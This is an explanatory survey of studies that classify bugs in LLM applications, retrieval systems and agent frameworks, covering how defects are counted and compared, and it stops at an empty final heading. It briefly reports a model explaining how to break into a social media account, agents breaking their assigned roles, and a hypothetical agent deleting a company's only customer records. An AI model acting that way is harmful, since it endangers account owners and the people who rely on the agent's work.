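# What bug reports from LLM applications show about which failures dominate

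## How LLM applications are built and how their failures are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM application is software that calls such a model for part of its work, such as a help-desk chatbot, a program that summarizes contracts or an assistant that edits code. These applications can fail for reasons long familiar in software, such as a missing library or a wrong password, but they can also fail in newer ways, such as by giving a fluent but false answer. Users and developers report many of these failures on issue trackers, which are public lists where people discuss a project's problems. Researchers have read and classified thousands of these reports to learn which kinds of failure are most common. Their findings depend a good deal on how they divide up the software and how they calculate percentages from the reports.

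### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer types, "My headphones crackle. Can I send them back?" Ordinary code receives the message and looks up who the customer is. The request can fail before it reaches a model, because the login may have expired or the customer may have attached a photo in a format the code cannot read.

The assistant needs the shop's returns policy, which probably wasn't in the model's training data. Many applications retrieve such information with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides RAG into a storage phase and a query phase. In the storage phase, code extracts text from the shop's documents and cuts it into chunks, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning,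 and a database stores the vectors. In the query phase, the same embedding model turns the customer's question into a vector, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. Weber (2026) notes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the LLM plays no part in this basic kind of retrieval and only formulates an answer from the results. If the search returns last year's policy, or half of a rule that was split between two chunks, the model may well write a confident answer from that.

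Next, code assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read. Weber distinguishes an instruction that sets the model's general behavior, context such as the dialogue so far, and the task itself. The code also adds the retrieved passages and a description of any tools the model may use. Instructions can contradict each other or leave out a case, and the code may drop an earlier message by mistake. The prompt can also exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that it can handle in one call.

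The application then sends the prompt to the model, often over a network to the provider that hosts it. The provider may refuse the request because the shop has exceeded its quota or because this model does not accept one of the settings. If the request succeeds, the model may still write that the shop takes returns for ninety days when the policy in the prompt allows thirty.

Opening a return for a customer takes more than an answer from the model, because an LLM, in Weber's words, "cannot act; it can only produce text." To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its arguments, in this case "open return" with an order number and a reason. A separate controller parses that text and routes the call to the right function, a pattern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as direct invocation. Small differences in the text can break the parsing.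 Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, has an entry on slashes and special characters, which different model versions write differently. Code that compares the raw text can stop working when the developer moves to a newer model.

Then the tool runs. The shop's own system holds the function, the passwords and the database connection, and any of these may be faulty. A tool may also run correctly but do the wrong thing because the model picked the wrong tool. Finally, the application tells the customer what happened. If its code ignores an error message from the tool, it can tell the customer that a return has been opened when it hasn't. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds prompts, parses answers, runs tools and manages context.

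In the shop's assistant, a programmer may have fixed the sequence of model calls in advance. In an agent, the model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools. (Weber uses "agent" more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response.) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

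The prompt grows with every round because it includes the earlier messages and tool results, so a mistake early in the loop becomes input to later steps. A few hundred tool calls can also exhaust the context window. Codex guards against this by compacting the conversation, which replaces it with a shorter list of items, but losing a detail in compaction can derail the task. Many developers build on an agent framework, a library such as LangChain or CrewAI, instead of writing their own harness, so a defect in the framework can appear in many applications at once.

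### Root cause and symptom

A symptom is what a user or developer observes when something fails, such as a crash, a frozen screen or a wrong refund. The root cause is the defect in code, configuration or design that produces the failure. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) uses the older engineering terms "failure" for the symptom and "fault" for the root cause.

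A failure can appear in one part of an application and have its cause in another. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide covers applications in which Claude calls tools one after another when it could call them in parallel. The likely cause, according to the guide, is that the application formats the message history with each tool result in a separate message instead of all of them in one, although the behavior looks like a habit of the model. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that responded to the question "what can you do?" by starting a web search. The suspected cause was the code that chooses between sub-agents, but the developers fixed the problem by adding a prompt for describing the system's own capabilities.

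People can disagree about the root cause even when they have all the facts. Suppose the shop's customer agrees to the return, and the model calls the "open return" tool with a reason but no order number. The harness passes the call on, the function tries to process an empty value, and the assistant crashes.

One engineer files this failure under the model, because the tool's definition listed the order number as required, the number was in the conversation, and the model left it out. A colleague files it under the tool, because the tool's description never explained where to find an order number. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the colleague some support. It says that a missing required argument usually means the model had too little information to use the tool correctly, and it recommends writing a more detailed description during development.

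Someone else on the team calls it an integration failure, because nothing checked the model's call before it reached the function. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents a setting that restricts the model's output, token by token, to calls that match the developer's definition. Without it, the model may omit required fields and break the developer's functions. The harness could also have sent an error message back to the model, which would probably have tried again with the number filled in.

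All three accounts are true, and each corresponds to a repair that could have prevented the crash. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real case from CrewAI, in which the model called a tool for questioning a coworker but omitted the coworker's name, and the user received a raw Python error about an empty value. Not all harnesses enforce their tool definitions. The Codex definitions that Bolin prints, for example, mark certain arguments as required but leave strict mode off. The same omission can end the session, start a string of retries or put an error message on the screen, depending on how the harness handles the bad call.

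### Five classes of failure

Published classifications differ in their details, but five classes hold most of their categories.

| Class | Where the root cause lies | Example from the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Where components meet, though each works by its own specification | The harness sends a setting that this model does not accept |
| Prompt and context | In the instructions, history or documents that the model receives | The prompt contains last year's returns policy |
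| Tool | In a tool's description, code or access rights | The return function writes to the wrong customer's account |
| Model behavior | In what the model said or chose, given adequate input | The model invents a ninety-day return period |
| Conventional software or environment | In code, libraries or machines that would fail the same way without a model | A missing library stops the assistant from starting |

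Conventional faults occur even in the most specialized parts of these systems. Bolin mentions an early Codex bug in which the harness listed the available tools in an inconsistent order. The provider can reuse earlier computation only when the beginning of a new prompt exactly matches the old one, so the bug made requests more expensive without making any answer wrong.

Integration is the least clearly defined category. Shao and colleagues count something as an integration failure only if a developer could lessen it just by changing how the components interact, without retraining the model or patching an outside library. This broad definition includes badly worded prompts and invented answers that a better prompt would have made less likely. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) divides failures differently. Its reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct, while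 ambiguous prompts and lost context are a separate group. The narrower sense of integration, with prompts in a separate class, seems more useful for comparing studies, since poorly worded prompts and wrongly formatted data need different repairs.

Some researchers deliberately exclude a class of failures. Tan and colleagues sort integration defects into four groups (prompt and context, the interface to the model, tools, and the surrounding system), with no group for model errors on good input. Zhang and colleagues exclude what they call task-level failures, in which an agent misses its objective although the code works as intended. This is sensible for a study of frameworks, but their percentages cannot show how common such failures are.

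### From issue tracker to percentages

Most of the evidence comes from mining software repositories, which *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (Codabux, Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes as the analysis of records such as code, version histories, defect reports and archived discussions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure. It studies the failures that people reported when running or adapting three families of open models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) on their own machines.

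The researchers began with all 5,302 issues in the models' official repositories. A search for words such as "error", "crash" and "hang" cut these to 2,176. Two researchers then independently read the titles and descriptions and removed feature requests, usage questions and duplicates, which left 1,180. They then read the full record of each, including logs, screenshots and maintainers' replies, and kept the 705 in which they could confirm a failure. A third, senior researcher settled disagreements.

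Other teams use different filters. Zhang and colleagues accepted only closed bug reports with a linked code change that fixed the problem. This gives firmer evidence about the root cause, because the fix shows where the developers located it, but it excludes bugs that nobody fixed. LangChain accounted for 419 of their 820 candidate issues, so they randomly sampled 100 of the LangChain issues to keep one framework from dominating. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses issue trackers, code changes, material from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

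Researchers next label the reports, usually by hand. They seldom have ready-made categories, so they read some of the reports, write a short label for each, group the labels and tighten the definitions. This method is called open coding. Yu and colleagues developed their categories on a random fifth of the issues and tested them on issues they hadn't yet used. Two people working independently then gave each of the 705 issues separate labels for symptom and root cause.

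Cohen's kappa measures how far two people who label the same items independently agree beyond chance. It is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, or 85%. They would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is 0.69.

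A high kappa shows that two people apply the same definitions in the same way, but the definitions may still be poor. Annotators whose rule counts every missing argument as a model failure would agree perfectly about the shop's crash. A second team whose rule counts it as an integration failure would also agree perfectly among themselves, but would classify the crash differently from the first team.

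### Three meanings of "dominant"

Once every report has a label, the researchers divide the number of reports in each class by the total. The class with the largest share is dominant in the sense that it is reported most often. Factors other than the software also affect these counts. Yu and colleagues point to the size of a model's user community, its release date and its popularity.

The failure reported most often may not be the one that occurs most often. To find out, a researcher would need the number of requests or sessions that went wrong and the total number, and an issue tracker records neither. A single report may also represent many duplicates. Silent errors, which are wrong results with no crash, warning or error message, are easy to miss altogether. If users reported one crash in ten but only one silent error in a thousand, 100 crash reports would represent 1,000 crashes, while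 10 silent error reports would represent 10,000 silent errors.

"Dominant" can also mean most harmful. The total harm from a class of failure is its frequency multiplied by the average damage each time, and a count of reports is at best a rough guide to frequency. A missing library might delay a thousand developers by ten minutes each, while an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its customer records can do great harm in a single incident. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, care most about harm. They often start from a threat model, an explicit account of which harms to expect, what would cause them and how they would happen, and they may give top priority to a failure that no issue tracker has yet recorded.

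## Defects in 100 applications that retrieve documents for the model

*Vortex under Ripplet* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the first draft of *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, is an early study of these failures. The researchers looked through about 500 randomly chosen open-source projects that combine a model with a vector database and kept 100 with a real purpose and active users. They studied the version of each from May 22, 2024. Most were document question-answering tools, task managers or chatbots. About 85% used OpenAI's models, and more than 90% used LangChain.

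The team began with about 10,000 issue reports, of which just over 3,000 described bugs. The researchers kept closed reports only if the developers had patched the defect, and open reports only if the researchers could reproduce it, which left 320. They grouped these by root cause and effect, then searched for the same defects in the other applications, including those with no complaints. The final version of the paper, from February 2025, describes 546 defects in 18 patterns, including the 320 that users had reported and 226 that the researchers found themselves. They published the collection as a defect library called Hydrangea.

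### From the document to the answer

In 85% of the applications, the prompt could exceed the model's context window. The window has to hold both the prompt and the reply, so a prompt that barely fits cuts the reply short. Quivr, which answers questions about a user's files, sent the entire chat history with every question. ChatDocs put all the text of a PDF into the prompt, which could also exhaust the graphics card's memory.

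Missing checks on input formats affected 83% of the applications. IncarnaMind let users upload Markdown files (plain text with formatting marks), but the model sometimes misread the marks. If a PDF contained no recognizable text, the program crashed with a "list index out of range" error. AppifyAi accepted Excel files but had no code to convert them to a format a model could read.

A further 77% had prompts with unclear context. These prompts lacked facts or instructions that the model needed, so the model filled in something plausible.

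Imprecise retrieval affected 45% of the applications. The stored text closest to a query may not be what the user needs. The task manager babyAGI searched with the user's whole task, such as preparing a farewell, and found nothing relevant. It had already broken the task into steps, such as inviting guests and ordering food, which would have made better queries. In ChatDocs, a search for climate change returned cooking recipes because both mention temperature.

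Some retrieval defects arise earlier, when code prepares the documents. FastGPT cut text after a fixed number of characters, which could split a table. QnA used a character encoding meant for Western European languages, so it answered questions about Asian-language documents with garbled text. In another application, two documents on similar topics received the same vector, and the newer one overwrote the older. Shao and colleagues list these as separate patterns, although a user who gets a poor answer may be unable to tell whether the document was cut badly or the search missed the right text.

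Forty-four percent of the applications managed conversation history poorly. For example, a user told PDF-chatbot who had written a document, and it could repeat the name when asked. But four or five exchanges later, it replied that it had no access to such information.

Finally, 26% had trouble with the format of the model's output. The finance module of h2oGPT expected JSON, a common notation for structured data. The model occasionally wrote a tuple instead, a list that looks similar but uses a different notation, and the decoding failed. Even valid JSON could lack a required field or contain a date in the wrong format. Agents that read their next action from the model's text have the same weakness.

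### What the percentages count

All these figures are shares of applications, so an application with fifty user complaints about cut-off answers counts once. An application also counts once if the overlong prompt is visible in its code but has never caused anyone a problem.

The counts for the 18 patterns add up to 552, close to the total of 546 defects, so one defect is roughly one pattern found in one application. Dividing a pattern's count by 552 approximates its share of all defects, which is much smaller than the share of applications that have the pattern.

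| Pattern | Applications affected (2024 draft) | Applications affected (final version) | Rough share of all defects (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the context limit | 31% | 85% | 15% |
| Missing input-format validation | 23% | 83% | 15% |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 23% | 77% | 14% |
| Imprecise retrieval (in the draft, "improper similarity search") | 19% | 45% | 8% |
| Insufficient history management | 29% | 44% | 8% |
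| Incompatible output format | 13% | 26% | 5% |

No column shows the share of bug reports, because the authors found more than two in five of the defects through their own search.

The draft and the final version both describe 100 applications on the same date, so the software can't have become worse in between. The increase in the percentages probably comes from a more thorough search, wider definitions or both. The total number of defects rose much less, from 495 to 546, which suggests that the team also changed what it counted as one defect. Poor history management fell from the second most common of these six patterns in the draft to the fifth in the final version. The percentages are evidence that these defects were widespread in 2024, but they are a weak basis for ranking them.

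For some defects, the researchers counted only the applications in which the defect could occur, so the totals are much smaller than 100. Only 13 applications ran a model or a vector database on the user's own machine, and in 12 of those the components could compete for processor time or memory. DB-GPT, for example, froze when it launched two models that together needed 26 gigabytes on a graphics card with 24. Another group of 13 applications passed the model's output to time-sensitive tasks, and 10 of them had problems when the model and the task ran at different speeds.

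Of the 19 applications that issue commands to the operating system, 10 failed to keep different users' data apart. In the 24 applications that hold conversations over several turns, the researchers checked whether the user ends up with a complete result. LocalAGI could revise parts of an article on request and then stop without printing the finished text.

Twelve out of 13 is 92%, which is higher than the 85% for the context limit but represents 12 applications instead of 85. Because there are only 13 applications in the group, a single one changes the figure by almost eight percentage points.

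### Invented answers as prompt defects

ChatIQ is a Slack chatbot that answers questions from the chat history and uploaded files. When users asked about the specialty foods of certain cities, it described an inland city as producing seafood. Another user uploaded an invitation to a meeting about a work plan and asked what the meeting would cover. ChatIQ's answer included an annual gathering and a training plan for new employees, neither of which was in the invitation.

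Shao and colleagues acknowledge that language models' invented answers are an unsolved problem, but they classify both cases as unclear context in the prompt because a developer could make such answers less likely. For the food question, the application could search the web or a document store. For the meeting, the developer could add an instruction such as "Please precisely answer according to the given file."

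The study puts both cases in the same pattern, although they differ in whether the model had adequate input. When answering about the city's food, the model had no reliable source. When answering about the meeting, it evidently had the invitation, since its answer began with the work plan, but it made up the rest. Someone who uses "model behavior" only for errors on adequate input would put the food answer under prompt and context, and the meeting answer under the model.

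RealChar plays fictional or real characters in voice conversations. When a user asked "Are you an AI?", it said that it was. The researchers call this a lack of restrictions in the prompt, since the application was supposed to stay in character. The answer was true, so it is a defect only because of what this product was meant to do. The same pattern includes a case in which an OpenAI model, called without suitable restrictions, explained how to break into someone's social media account, which most people would call a failure in any product.

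All of this follows from the researchers' broad test for an integration failure. They count any failure that could be alleviated by changing how the components interact. Better instructions or more background material will make almost any kind of wrong answer somewhat rarer, so the test excludes very few of the model's mistakes. It is useful to developers, who usually can't retrain the model and need to know what they can change, but it is a poor way to measure how often the model is at fault.

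The team measured the effect of repairs in one case. DB-GPT turns plain-language requests into queries in the database language SQL. In the draft, the researchers gave it 1,534 requests from a public test set, and 24% of the resulting queries contained syntax errors. DB-GPT showed the user a generic error message and did not try to fix the query. According to the draft, simple correction rules, or a second attempt with the error message included in the prompt, could repair 70% of the faulty queries. In the final version, that share is only 26.9%. By that figure, nearly three-quarters of the syntax errors would remain after these integration changes, yet the application still counts as having an integration defect.

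The 18 patterns include no class for the model's own errors, so the model's share of the defects is zero by definition. Errors that begin in the model's output are spread over several patterns, including unclear context, missing restrictions and incompatible formats. We can't work out the model's share under a narrower definition from the percentages, because patterns like unclear context mix these errors with others.

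### What later researchers did with the categories

Tan and colleagues used Hydrangea to test LIDL, a tool released in January 2026 that uses language models to find the faulty lines behind a defect report. They describe Hydrangea as holding 888 defects from 105 applications, more than the 546 in the original study. They removed defects whose software version was no longer available or whose location was unclear. They also removed any that either annotator labeled "other" or on which the two annotators disagreed. This left 128 defects, and they added 18 from a collection of agent bugs, for a total of 146.

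The accuracy figures that Tan and colleagues report for each class imply that 54 of the 146 defects concern prompts and context, 51 the interface to the model, 24 tools and 17 the surrounding system. Prompts and context are the largest class at 37%, but this is weak evidence about applications outside the dataset. Cleaning removed about six in seven defects from Hydrangea, and a pure model error would have fit no class except "other". Tan and colleagues also warn that the distribution may differ from the real one.

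Their work does give firmer evidence that developers can fix these defects. Hydrangea contains no patches, so the team wrote one for each surviving defect, and tests that had to fail before the patch and pass after it. Automatic repair was much harder. When the researchers gave a language model the files that LIDL flagged, it produced a patch that passed all the tests for 17 of the 146 defects, or 11.64%.

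Counting reports instead of applications makes retrieval look less prominent. In *Configuring RAG Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) classified 654 closed issues from ten systems, including DB-GPT, FastGPT, PrivateGPT and Quivr. In 64% of the issues, a pipeline stage stopped with an explicit error, while 11% concerned low-quality answers. The retrieval stage accounted for 11% of the symptoms and 7% of the root causes. System startup accounted for 39% of the root causes, and document preparation for 27%.

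This is compatible with imprecise retrieval in 45% of applications, since a poor search usually causes a silent error. The two studies also differ in scope. Chen and colleagues included only issues connected with a setting that users can change, which excludes many wrong answers, however common they are.

In a third of the issues, the symptom appeared at a different stage from the cause. For example, a user of Obsidian-Copilot, an assistant for a note-taking program, chose a mode called "Active Note", believing the model would read the whole note. The software retrieved only the passages most similar to the question, and the user noticed only when the model gave a poor answer. Issues whose cause and symptom were at least two stages apart took a median of 161 hours to resolve, compared with 65 hours for the rest.

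In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of erroneous responses and labeled each with a type of error. Such a dataset can include failures that users would never report and that nobody would spot by reading the code.

### Longer context windows and enforced formats

The context-limit pattern is probably the most dated. The example in the final version by Shao and colleagues assumes a window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. In 2026 Tan and colleagues ran some of their tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, part of a family of models designed for contexts of a million tokens, more than 240 times as large. An application that resends the whole chat with every question would soon reach the smaller limit but might never reach the larger one in ordinary use, so the same code would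 fail less often with a newer model. But very long prompts still cost more and can make the answers less accurate. A larger window doesn't stop a search from returning recipes instead of climate reports, though a small collection of documents may now fit in the prompt without a search.

Enforced output formats prevent some format errors. As with strict tool calls, the provider makes the model's output match a schema, the developer's description of the required fields and types. With such a schema, h2oGPT's finance module should no longer receive a tuple. The schema doesn't ensure that the amount in a field is correct, and the application still has to handle a refusal or a reply cut off at the token limit.

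Developers also have to switch the feature on. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 projects, including those studied by Shao and colleagues, for coding habits that make failures more likely. Its detection tool found code that expects structured data but doesn't enforce it in 43.6% of the projects, a habit the paper links directly to the incompatible-output pattern. In 42.1%, the tool found calls with no explicit limit on tokens, waiting time or retries, a habit that partly overlaps with the context-limit pattern.

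These are estimates, because the tool examines one file at a time and misses limits set elsewhere in the project. In a hand-checked sample, 26 of its 30 warnings about unenforced structure were correct, and the tool missed 8 of the 34 real cases.

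## Bugs in agent frameworks and open-source agent projects

If the online shop built its support assistant on an agent framework such as LangChain or CrewAI, its programmers might write only the "open return" function and some instructions, and the framework would supply most of the harness. Five teams have classified large collections of bugs from such frameworks and from agents built with them.

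Zhang and colleagues examined 409 bugs that maintainers had fixed in the core code of five frameworks: AutoGen (146 bugs), LangChain (88), SmolAgents (81), CrewAI (77) and LangGraph (17). *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used code changes to identify 1,026 bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 998 reports about CrewAI and LangChain, some of them still open.

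The other two teams looked beyond the best-known frameworks. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and code changes in 40 popular Python projects. However, 234 of the faults came from frameworks and only 37 from applications, with the rest from libraries and tools. *When Agents Fail* comes closest to applications, because it leaves out the framework makers' own repositories and covers bugs that developers met while building agents. Its current version has 1,268 posts and code snippets (an earlier version had 1,187), of which 951 come from Stack Overflow.

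### Ordinary programming faults

More than half of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied could have occurred in almost any software.

| Root cause | Bugs | Share of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| General programming | 212 | 51.8% |
| Agent-specific: model-related | 48 | 11.7% |
| Agent-specific: context | 24 | 5.9% |
| Agent-specific: orchestration (the order and coordination of steps) | 16 | 3.9% |
| Documentation | 51 | 12.5% |
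| Dependencies and environment | 47 | 11.5% |
| Misuse by the user | 11 | 2.7% |

The most common programming fault, with 51 bugs, was a case the developers had not handled. AutoGen, for example, did not support PowerShell, a scripting language used mainly on Windows. It gave PowerShell code the wrong file extension, and the component that runs code rejected it. In another AutoGen bug, the framework closed its connection to a search service too early, so later tool calls failed. An agent may trigger such failures by trying to run a script or a search, but a programmer can fix them without knowing anything about the model.

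Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older generation of frameworks. Mistakes in the code's logic caused 38.0% of the bugs, misuse of an API (the set of functions that one piece of software offers to another) caused 24.7%, and wrong or missing parameters caused 15.6%. Their scheme has no category for prompts or the model. If a framework sent a model provider a setting that the provider doesn't accept, Xue and colleagues might have filed the bug under parameters, whereas Zhang and colleagues would have called it model-related.

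Developers who build agents on top of frameworks make ordinary mistakes too. In *When Agents Fail*, logic bugs are the largest class in both main sources, making up 22.6% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 30.2% of those from GitHub. They include calling the wrong function for the task, leaving out code and failing to check a condition.

### Mismatches between the framework and the model

Of the 48 model-related faults in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 25 concerned the requests a framework sent to a model and 19 concerned the responses it got back. The remaining four had other causes, such as incorrect data about what a model supports.

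AutoGen-6116 is a bug in a request. Many model APIs let an application send system messages, which contain general instructions, separately from what the user types. AutoGen could send several system messages in one request, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash responded only to the last one. If the shop had put its returns policy in the first system message and its rules on tone in the second, the assistant would have answered in the right tone but without using the policy.

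AutoGen's developers fixed the bug by making the framework merge all system messages into one before sending a request to any model whose name starts with "gemini-". The fix took a few lines of ordinary code, but someone who saw only the conversation would probably have blamed the model for ignoring its instructions.

LangChain-31511 shows the same kind of mismatch in a model's response. Some models send a tool call in pieces as they generate it. Alibaba's Qwen3 included the tool's name and identifier only in the first piece, and LangChain could not put the pieces back together until its developers added code for this case.

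AutoGen had 28 of these 48 faults, which made up 19% of its bugs, while CrewAI had one among its 77 bugs. The overall figure of 11.7% therefore depends on how many bugs each framework contributed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoGen has more of these faults because it supports many different model services. Shah and colleagues have a similar category, model interface instability, which accounts for 11.6% of the root causes in their study. In one case, an update to OpenAI's client library removed support for a time-limit setting that AutoGen still used, so AutoGen's requests failed. The two percentages are almost equal, but the definitions differ, because Shah and colleagues emphasize interfaces that change over time, whereas the fault involving Gemini's system messages could occur even if Gemini had always handled them the same way.

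Zhang and colleagues also recorded where in the framework each bug was. What they call the intelligence layer, which contains prompts, connections to models and code for parsing answers, had the most bugs, 101 of the 409 (25%). The orchestration layer, which coordinates agents and steps, came second with 20%.

Models don't appear to cause most of the trouble in the intelligence layer, since only 44 of its 101 bugs had an agent-specific root cause. The rest were mostly the same kinds of fault that occur elsewhere in the code. The layer had the most bugs in AutoGen and in LangChain and LangGraph combined, but CrewAI had more in orchestration, and SmolAgents had more in the layer that runs tools and code. The researchers call the intelligence layer's 25% share of all bugs the highest "bug density", but that figure doesn't account for how much code each layer contains.

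| Layer | Bugs | Fixes that came with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (prompts, models, parsing) | 101 | 47% |
| Orchestration | 82 | 66% |
| Action (tools and code execution) | 62 | 61% |
| Knowledge (memory and retrieval) | 56 | 45% |
| Infrastructure | 54 | 31% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the 47% disproportionately low for the layer with the most bugs. It is well below the figure for orchestration but close to the average of 51% for these five layers. Developers neglected tests for infrastructure more than tests for this layer.

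A bug like AutoGen-6116 is still hard to catch in advance. A test that checks whether AutoGen merges the messages doesn't need to call a model, but nobody would think to write it before trying Gemini and learning how it treats several system messages. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that conventional regression tests, which check that old features still work, dominate testing in agent projects. Tests of how an agent uses tools over several steps are much less systematic.

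### Eight faulty prompts

Only 8 of the 409 bugs, or 2%, were faults in prompts. One of them, SmolAgents-606, affected a manager agent, which delegates work to other agents. SmolAgents' default system prompt for the manager listed "request" as the only argument the manager could pass to a team member, but the code required an argument called "task". Delegation failed when the manager followed the prompt. The fix corrected the prompt's wording.

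In the other 16 context faults, the framework lost, mislabeled or failed to pass on information. SmolAgents, for instance, first asks a model for a plan and then asks it to act. It put the plan into the conversation as an assistant message, and some models continued planning instead of acting. The developers added a user message after the plan with the words "Execute the plan."

A framework contains relatively few prompts of its own, because the developers who use it write most of them. Zhang and colleagues would class a badly written prompt in an application's code as an application-level bug, which their study excludes. *When Agents Fail* includes such bugs, and its figures for prompting bugs are about three times as high but still small, at 6.3% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 5.6% of those from GitHub.

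Both figures are far below the 77% of retrieval applications in which Shao and colleagues found unclear context in the prompt. They checked every application's code for this defect, whereas a bad prompt appears on a forum or in a code fix only after someone notices it and, usually, recognizes it as a bug.

### Schema mismatches

Shah and colleagues found that the most common root cause in their sample, at 28.0%, was "data schema mismatch", in which one component produces data in a form that the next can't handle.

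The percentages in this study don't all have the same base. The researchers analyzed 385 items, but the counts in their tables add up to 370 for fault types, 352 for symptoms and 361 for root causes. The 28.0% is 101 of the 361 items counted by root cause, and would be 26.2% of all 385. Some of the items may not have been faults, because the team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to select the 13,602 issues and code changes from a larger set. In a check on 68 hand-labeled items, GPT-4.1 identified 97% of the real bugs but was right 83% of the time overall, so most of its errors were non-bugs that it labeled as bugs.

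| Root cause | Share of 361 | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Schema mismatch between components | 28.0% | 101 |
| Drift in dependencies | 21.9% | 79 |
| Management of the agent's state | 14.1% | 51 |
| Unstable interface to the model | 11.6% | 42 |
| Errors lost or passed on badly | 8.0% | 29 |
| Seven smaller categories | 16.3% | 59 |

Shah and colleagues attribute schema mismatches mainly to a clash between the loose output of a model and the strict requirements of ordinary software, as when the finance module expected JSON and received a tuple. But several of their examples don't depend on a model's output. MindsDB, which connects AI systems to databases, failed because its code mishandled missing values. Haystack crashed when a function returned nothing to a component that expected a pair of values. The 28.0% therefore includes faults that weren't caused by badly formatted model output.

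Other studies measure that more directly and get lower figures. Zhang and colleagues found that frameworks failed to handle a model's response in 19 of 409 bugs, or 4.6%. Parsing bugs, which occur when code can't read the model's output, account for 3.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs in *When Agents Fail* and 0.5% of those from GitHub. The researchers think developers mostly encounter these bugs early in building an agent and fix them before publishing the code.

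State management, the third-largest cause, concerns the record that an agent keeps of its messages, tool results and progress. In Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory, different steps created this record with different fields, and the program crashed when a later step tried to read a missing field. State faults can also make an agent behave oddly without crashing. Shah and colleagues found 24 cases in which an agent repeated steps, lost track of what it was doing or broke its assigned role, and traced 12 of them to state management.

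The sample is too small to settle the order of the top two causes. The team sampled 385 items to get a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence (n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385). Schema mismatches were 6.1 points more common than dependency drift in the sample, but the margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, so dependency drift could be the more common cause among all 13,602 items. For the 37 faults from applications alone, the margin of error for a percentage is up to 16 points.

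### Dependency drift and faulty documentation

A framework depends on dozens of other software packages, each with its own developers and release schedule. Shah and colleagues use the term "dependency drift" for faults that arise when these packages change, or no longer suit the framework or the machine it runs on. Dependency drift accounts for 79 of the 361 root causes in the study and caused 26 of the 28 installation failures. Haystack, for example, failed after another project reorganized how it specified its dependencies. Users couldn't install CrewAI on Windows because it required uvloop, which doesn't support Windows. As that case shows, the category also includes incompatibilities that need not involve any change.

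Zhang and colleagues put dependencies and environments at 11.5%, about half as much. In *When Agents Fail*, missing or conflicting requirements caused 14.1% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 13.0% of the GitHub bugs. The paper mentions that LlamaIndex alone released more than 140 versions in 2024.

Frameworks can break when other software changes, and changes to a framework can break the agents developers have already built on it. Zhu and colleagues attribute 223 of their 998 reports (22%) to this second problem, API incompatibility, and only 35 (3.5%) to the surrounding software. Developers can partly protect themselves by pinning every package to an exact version. That prevents sudden breakage, but it also keeps old bugs in place and doesn't stop a model provider from changing its service.

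Rapid change also makes documentation go out of date. Zhang and colleagues attribute 51 bugs (12.5%) to documentation. In 32 of these the example code was wrong, in 10 the documentation omitted a restriction, and in 9 it described an older version.

In CrewAI-2647, a developer using models from a company other than OpenAI turned on a planning feature and got an authentication error. The feature used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini without notice, so it needed an OpenAI key, and the documentation didn't mention this. The researchers classified the bug as a documentation problem, but the design could also be at fault, since few people would expect turning on planning to switch to another company's model.

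Zhu and colleagues attribute 7.5% of their reports to differences between documentation and software, even though they removed simple typos and requests for more documentation. Shah and colleagues attribute only 1.4% to outdated documentation, but they excluded items from the example sections of repositories, which probably removed many cases of the type most common in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

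### Error messages and wrong results

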